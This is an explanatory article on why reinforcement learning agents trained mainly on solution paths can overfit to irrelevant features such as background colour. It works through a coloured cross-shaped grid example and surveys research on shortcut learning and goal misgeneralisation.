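# Spurious correlations on optimal trajectories: how a policy trained only on solution paths can overfit to features such as background colour

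## Background: what an agent trains on once it has solved its tasks

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error how to act to collect reward. Agents that do very well in the situations they trained on often fail in slightly different ones, and one cause is the data they train on. An agent that has solved its training tasks keeps taking the same few paths to the goal. On those paths, an irrelevant feature such as the background colour may happen to perfectly predict the right action, and a neural network trained on them can come to depend on that feature.

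### A maze of seven squares

Most of the vocabulary fits into one small maze:

```
1  2  3  4  G
      5
      6
```

The agent starts in square 1 and the goal is G. Squares 5 and 6 form a dead end below square 3. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. Entering G gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one run from start to finish). Every other move gives a reward of 0.

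A state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, which here is just the square the agent stands on. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, where a reward that arrives t steps after the first move is multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The value of a state is the expected return from there on. With γ = 0.9 and the best possible play, square 4 has a value of 1, square 3 has 0.9, square 2 has 0.81 and square 1 has 0.729. Square 5, three moves from the goal, has 0.81, and square 6 has 0.729. The states, actions, rewards, rule for moving between states, starting state and discount factor together form a Markov decision process.

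An optimal policy earns the highest possible return. In this maze, it goes right in squares 1 to 4 and up in squares 5 and 6. The optimal trajectory, or solution path, is the sequence of states the agent visits and actions it takes when it acts optimally from its starting state. Here, the agent goes right from square 1 through squares 2, 3 and 4 to G, without entering the dead end.

The policy "always go right" earns 0.729 from square 1, the same as the optimal policy. From square 5, however, it pushes the agent against a wall until the episode times out. Runs from square 1 will never reveal this difference as long as both policies follow the solution path without a slip.

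### Contexts, and testing on new ones

A single maze with one starting square is too narrow a setting for most purposes. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out that much research had evaluated policies in the same environment they were trained in, and that these policies often did badly when the environment changed even slightly. They study the problem using the contextual Markov decision process, a formalism they credit to Hallak and colleagues (2015).

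The state consists of an underlying state, which changes as the agent acts, and a context, which stays fixed throughout an episode and varies only between episodes. The state space is S = S′ × C, where S′ is the set of underlying states and C is the set of contexts, and any transition from one context to another within an episode has probability zero. In the maze, the context might consist of the starting square, the position of the goal and the colour of the floor, which the environment draws at the start of each episode and the agent cannot change.

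In the corresponding test, zero-shot policy transfer, the agent trains on one set of contexts and the experimenter then measures its return on another set, with no further learning allowed. A standard example is Procgen, a suite of video games from OpenAI in which a random seed determines each level. As Kirk and colleagues describe the usual protocol, an agent trains for 25 million steps on a fixed set of 200 levels of a game and is then tested on the game's full range of levels. They also discuss the generalisation gap, the return on the training contexts minus the return on the test contexts. A small gap alone is weak evidence, since a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero.

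From here on, we follow Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024), who make a simplifying assumption in *Training on More Reachable Tasks for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* that the agent observes everything about the context that affects rewards and transitions. The context is then part of what the agent sees, so square 2 on a blue floor and square 2 on a red floor are different states. Contexts differ only in their starting state, so a starting state identifies a context, and we can treat any state as the start of some possible context.

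### Reachable and unreachable

The agent can reach only some of those possible contexts during training. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023) defines a state as reachable if some sequence of actions, performed in the training contexts, has a non-zero probability of ending there, whether or not the agent ever performs that sequence.

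Suppose the agent trains only in the maze above, on a blue floor, always from square 1. Square 6 on a blue floor is a reachable state because "right, right, down, down" leads to it, even though a well-trained agent never goes there. A test episode that starts in that state is therefore a reachable context. A test episode on a white floor is an unreachable context because no action changes the floor's colour.

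A policy that is optimal in every reachable state is also optimal in every reachable context, because everything the agent can encounter from a reachable state is itself reachable. A large enough lookup table of the reachable states would therefore pass a test on reachable contexts, and Weltevrede and colleagues concede that "generalisation" may be the wrong word for this case. Memorising those states does not help on the white floor, where the policy has to apply something it learned on blue. Whether it can do so depends on which features of the blue states it came to rely on.

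### What the agent trains on

Two algorithms recur throughout this literature, and they differ in where their training data come from.

The first is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO alternates between collecting data and updating the policy. The agent runs its current policy for a while and records what happens. The algorithm then makes several passes over that record, raising the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowering the probability of the others. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move far from the old policy in one round. In one of the experiments of Weltevrede and colleagues, each record covered 12,800 steps and PPO made five passes over it, so a full run of 8 million steps took 625 rounds. Researchers call this on-policy learning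 because the training data always come from the current policy or one very close to it.

Deep Q-learning, or DQN, is off-policy, meaning it can learn from data gathered by an older or different policy. Its network estimates, for each state and action, the expected return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. For every recorded step, the algorithm computes a target that the network should output, which is the reward received plus γ times the network's own highest estimate for the next state. In the maze, going right from square 3 gives no reward and leads to square 4, whose best action has a value of 1, so the target is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The algorithm stores the steps in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. The buffer usually has a fixed size, so new steps replace the oldest ones. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced this combination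 of Q-learning and replay for learning games from raw pixels, and Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that performance deteriorated severely when the developers switched replay off.

Both algorithms need to explore, which means sometimes taking actions other than the one that currently looks best. DQN usually explores with an ε-greedy policy, which picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. Training starts with ε at or near 1 and lowers it over time. PPO explores by sampling actions from a stochastic policy, and OpenAI's guide *Proximal Policy Optimization* notes that this policy typically becomes "progressively less random" during training. Some implementations slow this change by adding a bonus for randomness.

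The training data therefore become less varied once the agent has learned the solution path. In the maze, an agent with ε = 1 moves at random, and a quarter of its moves from square 3 take it down into the dead end. With ε = 0.01 and a policy that follows the solution path, it goes down from square 3 with probability 0.01 × 1/4, or about once in 400 episodes. To reach square 6, it must make the same unlikely move again from square 5. If the policy has learned to go back up from square 5, the agent reaches square 6 about once in 160,000 episodes.

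A replay buffer delays this narrowing but doesn't prevent it. Weltevrede and colleagues trained DQN for 8 million steps on Four Rooms, a grid of four rooms connected by doorways. ε fell from 1 to 0.01 over the first million steps, and the buffer held 500,000 steps, so by step 1.5 million it contained nothing from the more random phase. For the remaining 6.5 million steps, the network trained on data from an almost greedy agent, with only a small bonus for rarely tried actions to vary its route. They also say that most algorithms, including off-policy ones, collect mainly on-policy data towards the end of training.

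In a single task this is harmless, and even efficient. If the agent always starts the maze from square 1, acting optimally in squares 1 to 4 guarantees the highest possible return, so it doesn't need to learn what to do in the dead end. (If the floor were slippery and the agent sometimes slid into square 5, the optimal policy would visit that square too, and the agent would keep training there.) Weltevrede and colleagues call any learning about states the optimal policy doesn't visit wasted effort, because it may use up some of the network's limited capacity.

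Even with several training contexts, it can be hard to tell from the training score that an agent has neglected some reachable states. In 2023, Weltevrede and colleagues trained DQN agents on 40 starting states in a four-room grid, with a buffer large enough to keep every step. They varied only how long the exploration rate ε took to fall, from 50,000 steps to the full run of 500,000. The agents that explored for longer acted optimally in a larger fraction of the reachable states, but their return on the training contexts hardly changed.

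### Spurious correlations, and the claim about solution paths

Narrow data leaves the network ignorant of the dead end. It also causes a problem with what the network learns about the states it does see. This second problem is easiest to explain with image classification.

Suppose a network learns to tell cows from camels, and in every training photograph the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand. The colour of the ground then predicts the label perfectly. This is a spurious correlation, a statistical link between a feature and the right output that holds in the training data but not in general. If the network relies on the ground, the ground is a shortcut feature, and the network is likely to label a cow on a beach as a camel. The correlation in the data does not guarantee that the network will learn the shortcut, because it could in principle rely on the animal's shape instead.

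A reinforcement learning agent gathers its own training data, whereas a collection of photographs is put together before training begins. The agent's policy determines which states appear together in the data, an effect called policy confounding. A correlation can therefore be perfect on the solution paths even if it is absent from the environment as a whole. For example, floor colour could correlate with the direction to the goal in this way if each training context had its own colour and its own direction.

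On the optimal trajectories of a limited set of training contexts, an irrelevant feature can predict the right action perfectly. A policy that trains mostly on those trajectories is therefore likely to rely on the feature and to fail in unreachable contexts where the feature is new. Training on the other reachable states as well, with correct targets, breaks the correlation and makes the policy more likely to ignore the feature.

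Max Weltevrede, Caroline Horsch, Matthijs Spaan and Wendelin Böhmer, of Delft University of Technology, developed this argument over several papers. The 2023 paper, which Horsch did not co-write, found that more varied training data helped in unreachable contexts too, and suggested that the network's internal representations might be the reason. A first version of the fuller argument went online in June 2024, and the paper on reachable tasks followed that October. The current version, *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2026), appears in volume 7 of the *Reinforcement Learning Journal*. It gives more weight than the October 2024 version to the problem that training on extra states can make the agent's value estimates less accurate, which should itself hurt generalisation. In all of these papers, it remains a hypothesis that the network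 relies on the irrelevant feature because of the correlation. They infer this from two results, that policies fail on new contexts and that broader training helps.

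## A worked example: four grids with four background colours

In *Explore-Go*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) introduced a toy environment in which the background colour predicts the right action on the solution paths but not across the whole environment. They reused it in their two later papers. The environment is small enough that a reader can list every state and calculate how strong the correlation is.

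### The cross

The agent moves on a cross with the goal, G, in the centre:

```
.  .  N  .  .
.  .  n  .  .
W  w  G  e  E
.  .  s  .  .
.  .  S  .  .
```

Capital letters mark the ends of the arms, small letters mark the squares next to the goal, and dots are walls. The cross is assumed to reach the edges of the 5 × 5 grid, so each arm is two squares long. The agent can move down, left, right or up. Entering G gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other move gives 0, and the episode times out after 20 steps.

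The agent observes the grid as a 5 × 5 colour image. Each pixel is three numbers between 0 and 1, for red, green and blue, so the network receives 75 numbers. The goal's pixel is always dark green (0, 0.5, 0), and the pixel where the agent stands is dark red (0.5, 0, 0). The other 23 pixels, including walls, have the background colour, so the agent can only discover a wall by bumping into it.

There are four training contexts, each with its own starting arm and its own background:

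| Context | Start | Background | (red, green, blue) | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N | blue | (0, 0, 1) | down |
| 2 | E | green | (0, 1, 0) | left |
| 3 | W | red | (1, 0, 0) | right |
| 4 | S | magenta | (1, 0, 1) | up |

This example assumes specific starting arms for contexts 2 to 4 for concreteness, but nothing below depends on which arm is paired with which colour. The four test contexts, all unreachable, have the same starting squares on a white background (1, 1, 1).

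### Why the arm ends are connected

Weltevrede and colleagues added moves that take the agent directly between neighbouring arm ends, so the four ends form a ring around the cross. Moving right from N, for example, leads to E.

The example needs this ring because the only other way out of the northern arm is through G, and entering G ends the episode. Without the ring, an agent on a blue background could only stand on N and n. Colour would predict the best action in every reachable state, however much the agent explored. With the ring, the agent can reach any square on any background, which gives 4 colours × 8 squares = 32 reachable states, excluding the goal.

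A trained agent has no reason to use the ring. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.9, going straight down from N earns a return of 0.9, while the three-move detour through E earns 0.81. PPO's first batches contain many combinations of colour and position because the agent still wanders round the ring, but most of these disappear from the data as the policy improves.

### The table of colour against optimal action

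An optimal trajectory passes through two states before the goal, so the four training contexts have eight such states between them. Counting them by background and best action gives:

| On the optimal trajectories | Down | Left | Right | Up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Red | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Magenta | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The same count for all 32 reachable states gives:

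| All reachable states | Down | Left | Right | Up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Green | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Red | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Magenta | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Someone who knew only the background colour could always name the best action in the first case, and could only guess in the second.

Mutual information puts a number on the difference. It measures, in bits, how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Learning how a fair coin landed, for instance, is worth 1 bit. For the colour C and the optimal action A, the formula is

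I(C; A) = Σ p(c, a) × log₂[ p(c, a) / (p(c) × p(a)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of a colour c and an action a. Here p(c, a) is the share of states with both, p(c) is the share with colour c, and p(a) is the share with action a.

Only four pairs of colour and action occur on the optimal trajectories, each with a share of 1/4. Every colour and every action also has a share of 1/4. Each pair therefore contributes 1/4 × log₂[(1/4) / (1/16)] = 1/4 × 2 = 0.5 bits, so the mutual information is 2 bits, the maximum for four equally common actions. Over all reachable states, weighted equally, all 16 pairs occur, each with a share of 1/16. Then p(c, a) equals p(c) × p(a), so the logarithm and the mutual information are both 0. Longer arms would put more states in each cell without changing either result.

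The agent's position, by contrast, gives 2 bits of information about the best action in both cases. Colour and position therefore predict the best action equally well on the eight states of the optimal trajectories, so we cannot tell from the training return which one a policy uses.

The figure of 0 bits depends on the equal weighting. If nine tenths of the training data come from the optimal trajectories and the rest is spread evenly over all 32 states, the colour still matches the best action 92.5% of the time, and the mutual information is about 1.5 bits. This small amount of variety leaves the correlation strong, but it creates some examples that a policy based on colour alone gets wrong.

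### A rule that uses only the background

The simplest case of a colour-based policy on a white background can be worked out by hand. The following rule is an illustration, not a measurement of what any trained network does.

Let r, g and b be the red, green and blue values of the background. The rule gives each action an affine score, meaning a weighted sum of r, g and b plus a constant, and the agent takes the action with the highest score:

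- The action for context 1 (down) scores 1 − r − g.
- The action for context 2 (left) scores g.
- The action for context 3 (right) scores 1 − g − b.
- The action for context 4 (up) scores r + g + b − 1.

| Background | Down | Left | Right | Up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Green (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Red (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Magenta (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
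| White (1, 1, 1) | −1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

On each training colour, the correct action scores exactly 1 and the others score 0. No other affine scores do this, because each score has four adjustable numbers (three weights and a constant) and the four training colours are enough to determine them.

On a white background, "up" has the highest score, 2, wherever the agent stands. Magenta is the only training colour with two channels switched on, so the score for "up" has to rise with overall brightness, and white is brighter than magenta.

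From S, the agent reaches the goal by going up twice. From N, it pushes against the wall until the episode times out. From E or W, its first move up takes it along the ring to N, where it also gets stuck. It succeeds from one of the four arms, for an average return of 0.25, although it had a perfect score in training.

A different rule, also affine in the pixel values and just as simple, picks the best action in all 32 reachable states and on a white background. The three values of the agent's pixel add up to 0.5, which makes it darker than any background in the experiment (blue, green and red add up to 1, magenta to 2 and white to 3). The rule scores "down" by how much darker the two northern squares are than a pixel in the corner of the image, where the agent can never stand, and it scores the other actions in the same way using the other arms. The action for the arm that contains the agent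 always gets a positive score, and the other actions get 0.

So even a very simple network could represent a solution to the white test. The eight states on the optimal trajectories give no reason to prefer this solution to the colour rule, because both make no errors on them. If training tends to produce one of the two, the cause must be in the network or the learning algorithm, such as a bias towards features that are easy to learn.

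### PPO on white backgrounds

Weltevrede and colleagues compared PPO with an agent trained on a wider set of states. Both used a small fully connected network with hidden layers of 128, 64 and 32 units. With four possible actions, the policy network has about 20,000 adjustable weights, far more than needed to memorise 32 images. A second network of the same kind estimated values. Each run lasted 50,000 steps. PPO collected ten steps from each of four parallel copies of the environment and made three passes over those 40 steps before collecting more, for a total of 1,250 rounds.

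The second agent also used PPO, combined with Explore-Go, which starts every training episode with a phase of exploration. In this environment, the phase was up to eight random moves, with the number redrawn each episode. The agent then followed its ordinary policy from wherever it had ended up, and learned only from that part of the episode.

The data do not fully match the second table, because many of the random phases are short and the states are therefore unevenly spread. We can estimate the distribution from the rules of the environment if we assume that the agent goes straight to the goal once its ordinary policy takes over. About 46% of the states it trains on then lie in the context's own arm, 20% in each neighbouring arm and 13% in the opposite one. The mutual information between colour and best action falls from 2 bits to about 0.16. This fits what Weltevrede and colleagues write,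 that the training distribution "resembles" the one over all reachable states.

They repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds and plotted the mean return, with a 95% confidence interval, for the training contexts and the white ones. PPO performed approximately optimally in training but was "not consistently able to generalize" to the white contexts. The agent with wider training learned more slowly and ended with a similar training return, but did significantly better on the white contexts.

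More training data cannot explain that advantage. The 50,000 steps include the random moves, which the second agent did not learn from, so it trained on fewer steps than PPO did.

The mean return over 100 runs does not show how consistent the runs are. A policy that always takes its highest-scoring action can succeed from any number of the four white starting squares, so its average return in a single run is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The same mean could come from many runs that each fail in some arms, or from a mixture of runs that generalise perfectly and runs that fail almost everywhere. These are quite different findings about what PPO learns.

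Weltevrede and colleagues plot the undiscounted return, which is 1 if the agent reaches the goal within 20 steps and 0 otherwise. If we again assume arms of two squares, the cross is so small that an agent moving at random would succeed in about 84% of episodes. The colour rule succeeds in only 25%, because in the other episodes it repeats the same wrong action until time runs out.

This makes a high score on white harder to interpret. If the experimenters sample actions from the policy's probabilities, a policy that gives every action a similar probability on white will often reach the goal by chance. The number of steps would be more informative, because an optimal agent needs two, whereas a random one would need 12 on average without a time limit.

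### What failure on white leaves open

The result supports the claim that, in this environment, training on more of the reachable states made success on a new colour more likely. The explanation in terms of colour is less certain, because the experiment did not measure how much the policy relied on colour. Weltevrede and colleagues appropriately hedge this explanation, writing that the policy "likely overfits" to the correlation and that they "speculate" that the more diverse training states account for the better test result.

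A policy that chooses its action entirely by the agent's position can also fail on white, because it may locate the agent by a cue that only works on the training colours.

A rule that uses only the red channel can pick the best action in all eight states. The agent's pixel is redder than its surroundings on blue and green backgrounds (0.5 against 0) and less red on red and magenta backgrounds (0.5 against 1). On the optimal trajectories, the agent is in the northern arm only on blue and in the eastern arm only on green. The rule can therefore score "down" by how much redder the northern squares are than the corner, and "left" by how much redder the eastern squares are. It can score "right" and "up" by how much less red the western and southern squares are, respectively.

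On white, the agent's pixel is less red than the background everywhere. The rule still works in the western and southern arms, but in the northern and eastern arms it gives the correct action the lowest score of the four. It fails there even though it never used the background colour to choose an action. In a loose sense it has still overfitted to colour, but through a different mechanism from the one in the first table, where blue itself is the cue for "down".

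The comparison between the two agents has a similar gap. Wider training weakened the correlation, but it also raised the number of distinct images from roughly eight to 32, which might help for reasons unrelated to the correlation. A useful control would be to lengthen each arm to eight squares, so that the optimal trajectories alone contained 32 states while colour still gave the full 2 bits. If PPO still failed on white, the number of images could hardly explain the failure.

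### Swapping the training colours

A more direct test is to put the agent in one arm with another arm's background colour. Suppose it stands at N on green. The optimal action at N is "down", but on the optimal trajectories green always appeared with the eastern arm, where the optimal action is "left". The experimenter checks which action the trained policy prefers.

Both the square and the colour appeared in training, and only their combination is unusual. An unfamiliar colour therefore can't explain the policy's errors here, although it might on a white background.

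There are 12 such combinations of arm and colour, or 24 images with two squares per arm. They correspond exactly to the cells that contain a 0 in the first table. For each image, the experimenter would record whether the policy's preferred action matches the position, the colour or neither. The three rules above, all perfect on the optimal trajectories, come apart:

| Rule | On white | On swapped colours |
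|---|---|---|
| Background colour | Always takes context 4's action | Follows the colour in all 12 combinations |
| Darkness of the agent's pixel | Correct in every arm | Follows the position in all 12 |
| Redness of the agent's pixel | Wrong in two arms | Follows the position in 4, and rejects the position's action in 8, where the other three tie |

The first action is a better measure than the return here because it distinguishes agents that get the same return for different reasons. From N on green, an agent that follows the colour goes left to W and then gets stuck against the wall, for a return of 0. An agent that keeps going up from N also gets 0.

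Weltevrede and colleagues predicted that a policy trained only on the optimal trajectories would be unlikely to generalise to the missing cells of the table, "let alone" to a new colour. They repeated this prediction in October 2024, but their supporting experiment again used a new background colour. Swapping the colours would test the prediction about the missing cells. If PPO failed on white but followed the position when the colours were swapped, that would count against the shortcut explanation.

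With PPO, however, a correct answer on this test could be left over from early in training, when the agent encounters many of these combinations before its policy settles. An experimenter could rule this out by training a fresh network to output the best action on only the eight optimal-trajectory states. The agent with wider training has already trained on the swapped combinations, so success on them would show only that it had learned those states. Testing whether that agent generalises still requires the white background.

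## Why a network relies on colour when position would serve as well

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures its errors on the training data. In the coloured grid, a network can bring the loss to zero on the optimal trajectories using either colour or position, so which one it uses must depend on how the image encodes them and how the network learns.

A policy may still learn the wrong goal when its training includes a few counterexamples. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers an agent that should go to a piece of cheese, in mazes where "go to the corner" nearly always leads to the same behaviour. If the two goals require different behaviour in one episode in a thousand, and success earns a reward of 1, a policy that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.001 in average return. The paper proves that training for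 near-maximal expected return can produce a policy with the wrong goal if such episodes are rare enough.

### The gradient argument

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the right output) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). On the optimal trajectories, colour and position differ only in availability. A linear model is enough to show why this difference matters.

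Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, a study of robots trained on demonstrations, give the argument in an appendix. Their model has two inputs, a relevant feature u and an irrelevant feature v:

π(u, v) = ω₁u + ω₂v + b

The loss is the average squared difference between this output and the target y. Gradient descent repeatedly moves each weight in the direction that reduces the loss, by an amount proportional to the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. If both weights start at zero and b equals the average of y, the first gradients are

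- for ω₁: −2 E[(y − E[y])(u − E[u])]
- for ω₂: −2 E[(y − E[y])(v − E[v])]

where E means the average over the training data. Each gradient is −2 times the covariance between the feature and the target. Covariance grows with the spread of the feature as well as with the strength of the correlation. If both features correlate perfectly with y but the values of v lie three times as far apart, ω₂ gets three times the gradient.

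Xing and colleagues analyse only the first step, but a small example shows where training ends. Let y be +1 or −1 equally often, with u = y for position and v = 3y for colour. The first gradients are −2 and −6, so a learning rate of 0.01 gives weights of 0.02 and 0.06. When y = 1, position contributes 0.02 to the output and colour contributes 0.06 × 3 = 0.18. Colour contributes nine times as much because its larger spread increases both its weight and the value that the weight multiplies. The ratio stays the same at every later step, and training stops with weights of 0.1 and 0.3, when the contributions are 0.1 and 0.9. The output is then correct, so no error remains to increase the weight on position. If the features now conflict, with u = 1 and v = −3, the output is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and the model follows colour.

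Repeating a feature across many inputs has the same effect as increasing its spread, because each copy gets its own weight and the contributions add up. In the coloured grid, 23 pixels carry the background colour and one pixel shows the agent. In the swapped-colour test with the agent at N on green, position indicates "down" and colour indicates "left". After one step from zero weights, a linear model trained on the eight images ranks the actions by the total overlap between the new image and the training images that had each action. The overlap of two images is found by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results.

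The new image has an overlap of 22.25 with each of the two green training images. With the blue image in which the agent also stands at N, the overlap is only 0.5. The goal pixel contributes 0.25 in every case, so the shared colour is worth 22 and the shared position 0.25. The model goes left. (Green is the cleanest case. Magenta shares channels with red and blue, and one step is not enough to tell those colours apart.)

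### From linear models to deep networks

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) extends this kind of analysis with the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that records how much a training step on one example changes the output on another. In very wide networks, the kernel stays nearly constant during training, so the error along each eigenvector shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, t is time and λ is the eigenvalue. If one feature has an eigenvalue nine times as large as another's, then when training has removed 99% of the error along the first, it has removed only 40% along the second.

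Lim and colleagues show that, in linear networks, features shared by larger groups of training examples have larger eigenvalues and still carry more weight after training has converged. Their experiments with a small nonlinear network and with ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, gave consistent results.

Hermann and colleagues tested the effect of size by training ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape predicted the label. When both colours were equally predictive, the network relied more on the colour of the larger shape. If the difference in size was large enough, it did so even when the smaller shape's colour was more predictive. The researchers also trained networks to classify birds in photographs whose backgrounds usually matched the type of bird. Shrinking the background or removing its colour improved accuracy on birds whose backgrounds didn't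 match.

One result from Hermann and colleagues seems to contradict the gradient argument. They found a strong bias towards the more available feature in networks with nonlinear units, but hardly any in linear ones. This is probably because their two features sometimes conflicted in the training data, so there was a single best way to weight them, which a linear model can find whatever the scale of its inputs. On the optimal trajectories the features never conflict, so infinitely many weightings fit perfectly, and which one the network learns depends on the path gradient descent takes. Hermann and colleagues also prove that linear networks have no availability bias, but their proof concerns how sensitive the learned function is to rescaling a feature, not how it responds when two features conflict.

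### How simple the function is

Networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues. Each training example joined a handwritten digit, 0 or 1, to a photograph of a car or a truck, and either half was enough to predict the label. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph made no difference. Larger networks behaved the same way, and several standard remedies did not help.

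"Simple" is harder to define in general. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists several competing definitions, including functions with few linear pieces, functions that a small network can learn, and features that a linear model can read from a network before training. The bias also depends on the architecture. In Paren's experiments with artificial features of adjustable difficulty, Transformers handled noise better but had difficulty learning complex features, while plain fully connected networks kept improving on complex features as the data grew. The comparison is rough, since the Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings. *Position* (2026) raises the possibility that networks instead learn frequent patterns first, and that these may happen to be simple in natural data.

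In the coloured grid, colour and position are about equally simple to use, because an affine rule can use either. In a maze with walls, colour is simpler, because a policy that uses position has to work out a route, while one that uses colour only has to read a patch of background.

More data helps only if it contains cases where the simple rule fails. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. The total description length for a rule is L + N × D, where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of examples and D is the average number of extra bits per example due to the rule's imperfect predictions. If a position rule takes 300 bits more to describe than a colour rule, but the colour rule needs 0.1 more extra bits per example, the position rule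 gives the shorter total after 3,000 examples. In tests on coloured digits, networks switched features in the order the theory predicts.

On the optimal trajectories, D is zero for both rules, so the simpler rule keeps its advantage however large N becomes. By this account, collecting more episodes along the same paths will never favour the more complicated rule.

### The random seed

The linear example started from zero weights, but real networks start from random ones. In that example, v is always 3u, so training changes the two weights in the ratio 1 to 3 and leaves 3ω₁ − ω₂ unchanged. If the weights start at 0.8 and −0.2, they end at 0.88 and 0.04. The training loss is still zero, but position now supplies 88% of the output. Small initial weights make such reversals less likely when one feature is much more available.

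In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), networks learned to classify sequences of brackets. They could succeed on the training data by checking either that the brackets nested properly or that there were equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Training could lead to either rule, and the two could be told apart only on sequences outside the training distribution that had equal numbers of each bracket but did not nest properly.

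In reinforcement learning, the most extensive study of random seeds is *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023). It followed up a 2022 result by Di Langosco and colleagues, who trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze. When the maze instead contained a yellow gem and a red line, the agents usually went to the gem, which suggested that they had learned the goal's colour rather than its shape.

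Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that shrinking the images for the agent had made the line invisible about half the time, but had hidden the gem only about a fifth of the time. They therefore built a simpler version with 5 × 5 mazes and objects in pure colours. This also cut each training run from 40 hours to 40 minutes, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them on over 10 million episodes.

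One hundred agents were first trained to reach a yellow line. Only the random seed differed between them, and it determined their initial weights and training mazes. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, most agents still preferred the gem. When the line was green, many preferred it, while others still went to the gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how images encode colour. Yellow combines the red and green channels, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either. They hypothesise that agents using mainly the green channel went to the green line, and agents using the red channel went to the gem. With a black background, agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one. Their preference in that test explained 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

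The channels alone can't explain the agents' preferences, though. A yellow gem and a green line are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that used only this channel would need another feature, perhaps shape, to choose between them. Another 100 agents were trained to reach a red line on black, which is visible in only one channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected these agents to prefer a yellow line to a red gem, and don't explain why they split about evenly instead.

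Some preferences were also very rare. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well, so this preference probably would not have appeared in just a few training runs.

### Predicting preferences from the training history

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether an agent's training history predicts which features it will pursue. They used PPO to train agents in random 8 × 8 mazes, each containing a goal object such as a red cross. An agent trained with a red cross could succeed equally well by going to anything red or to any cross.

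They trained one agent on each of 12 combinations of colour and shape for 3 million steps. They then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, each copy on a different second goal, which gave 108 agents in total. To measure preferences, they placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, if any. They ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, which included a new colour and two new shapes.

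The preferences were fairly coherent. A single score for each object, fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs, predicted which object the agent preferred in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape generally influenced the choice more than colour, but this depended on the particular shape and colour. An agent trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red objects. Black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest influence.

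Agents also kept preferences from earlier training. One that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, training on the first could stop the agent from learning the second properly. An agent that trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red even more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. The linear model suggests that this happens because red already produces the right behaviour, leaving little error from which to learn about the cross. *Representation biases* (2025) reports a related effect in networks' internal representations, where training on the harder of two features first reduced the easier one's advantage.

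Brown and Young then built a small model of this process, which they call latent policy gradients. It describes an agent by ten numbers, w, in place of the network's 4.8 million parameters. The value of an object is

value = φ · Sw

where φ is a list of ones and zeros for the object's colour and shape, and S is a table of numbers that describes how readily agents learn each feature and how much training on one feature affects another. A higher value means a higher probability that the agent goes to the object. The method simulates training by adjusting w to make the agent reach each goal in turn, and then uses the final w to predict its choices between new objects.

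The fitted table shows how the two features of a goal share its value. Starting from w = 0, training on a red cross gives 67% of the value to the cross shape and 33% to red. Training on a red diamond gives 44% to the diamond shape and 56% to red. These shares match the preferences of the two agents above. The calculation is much like the linear example, but uses each feature's learning strength instead of its squared spread.

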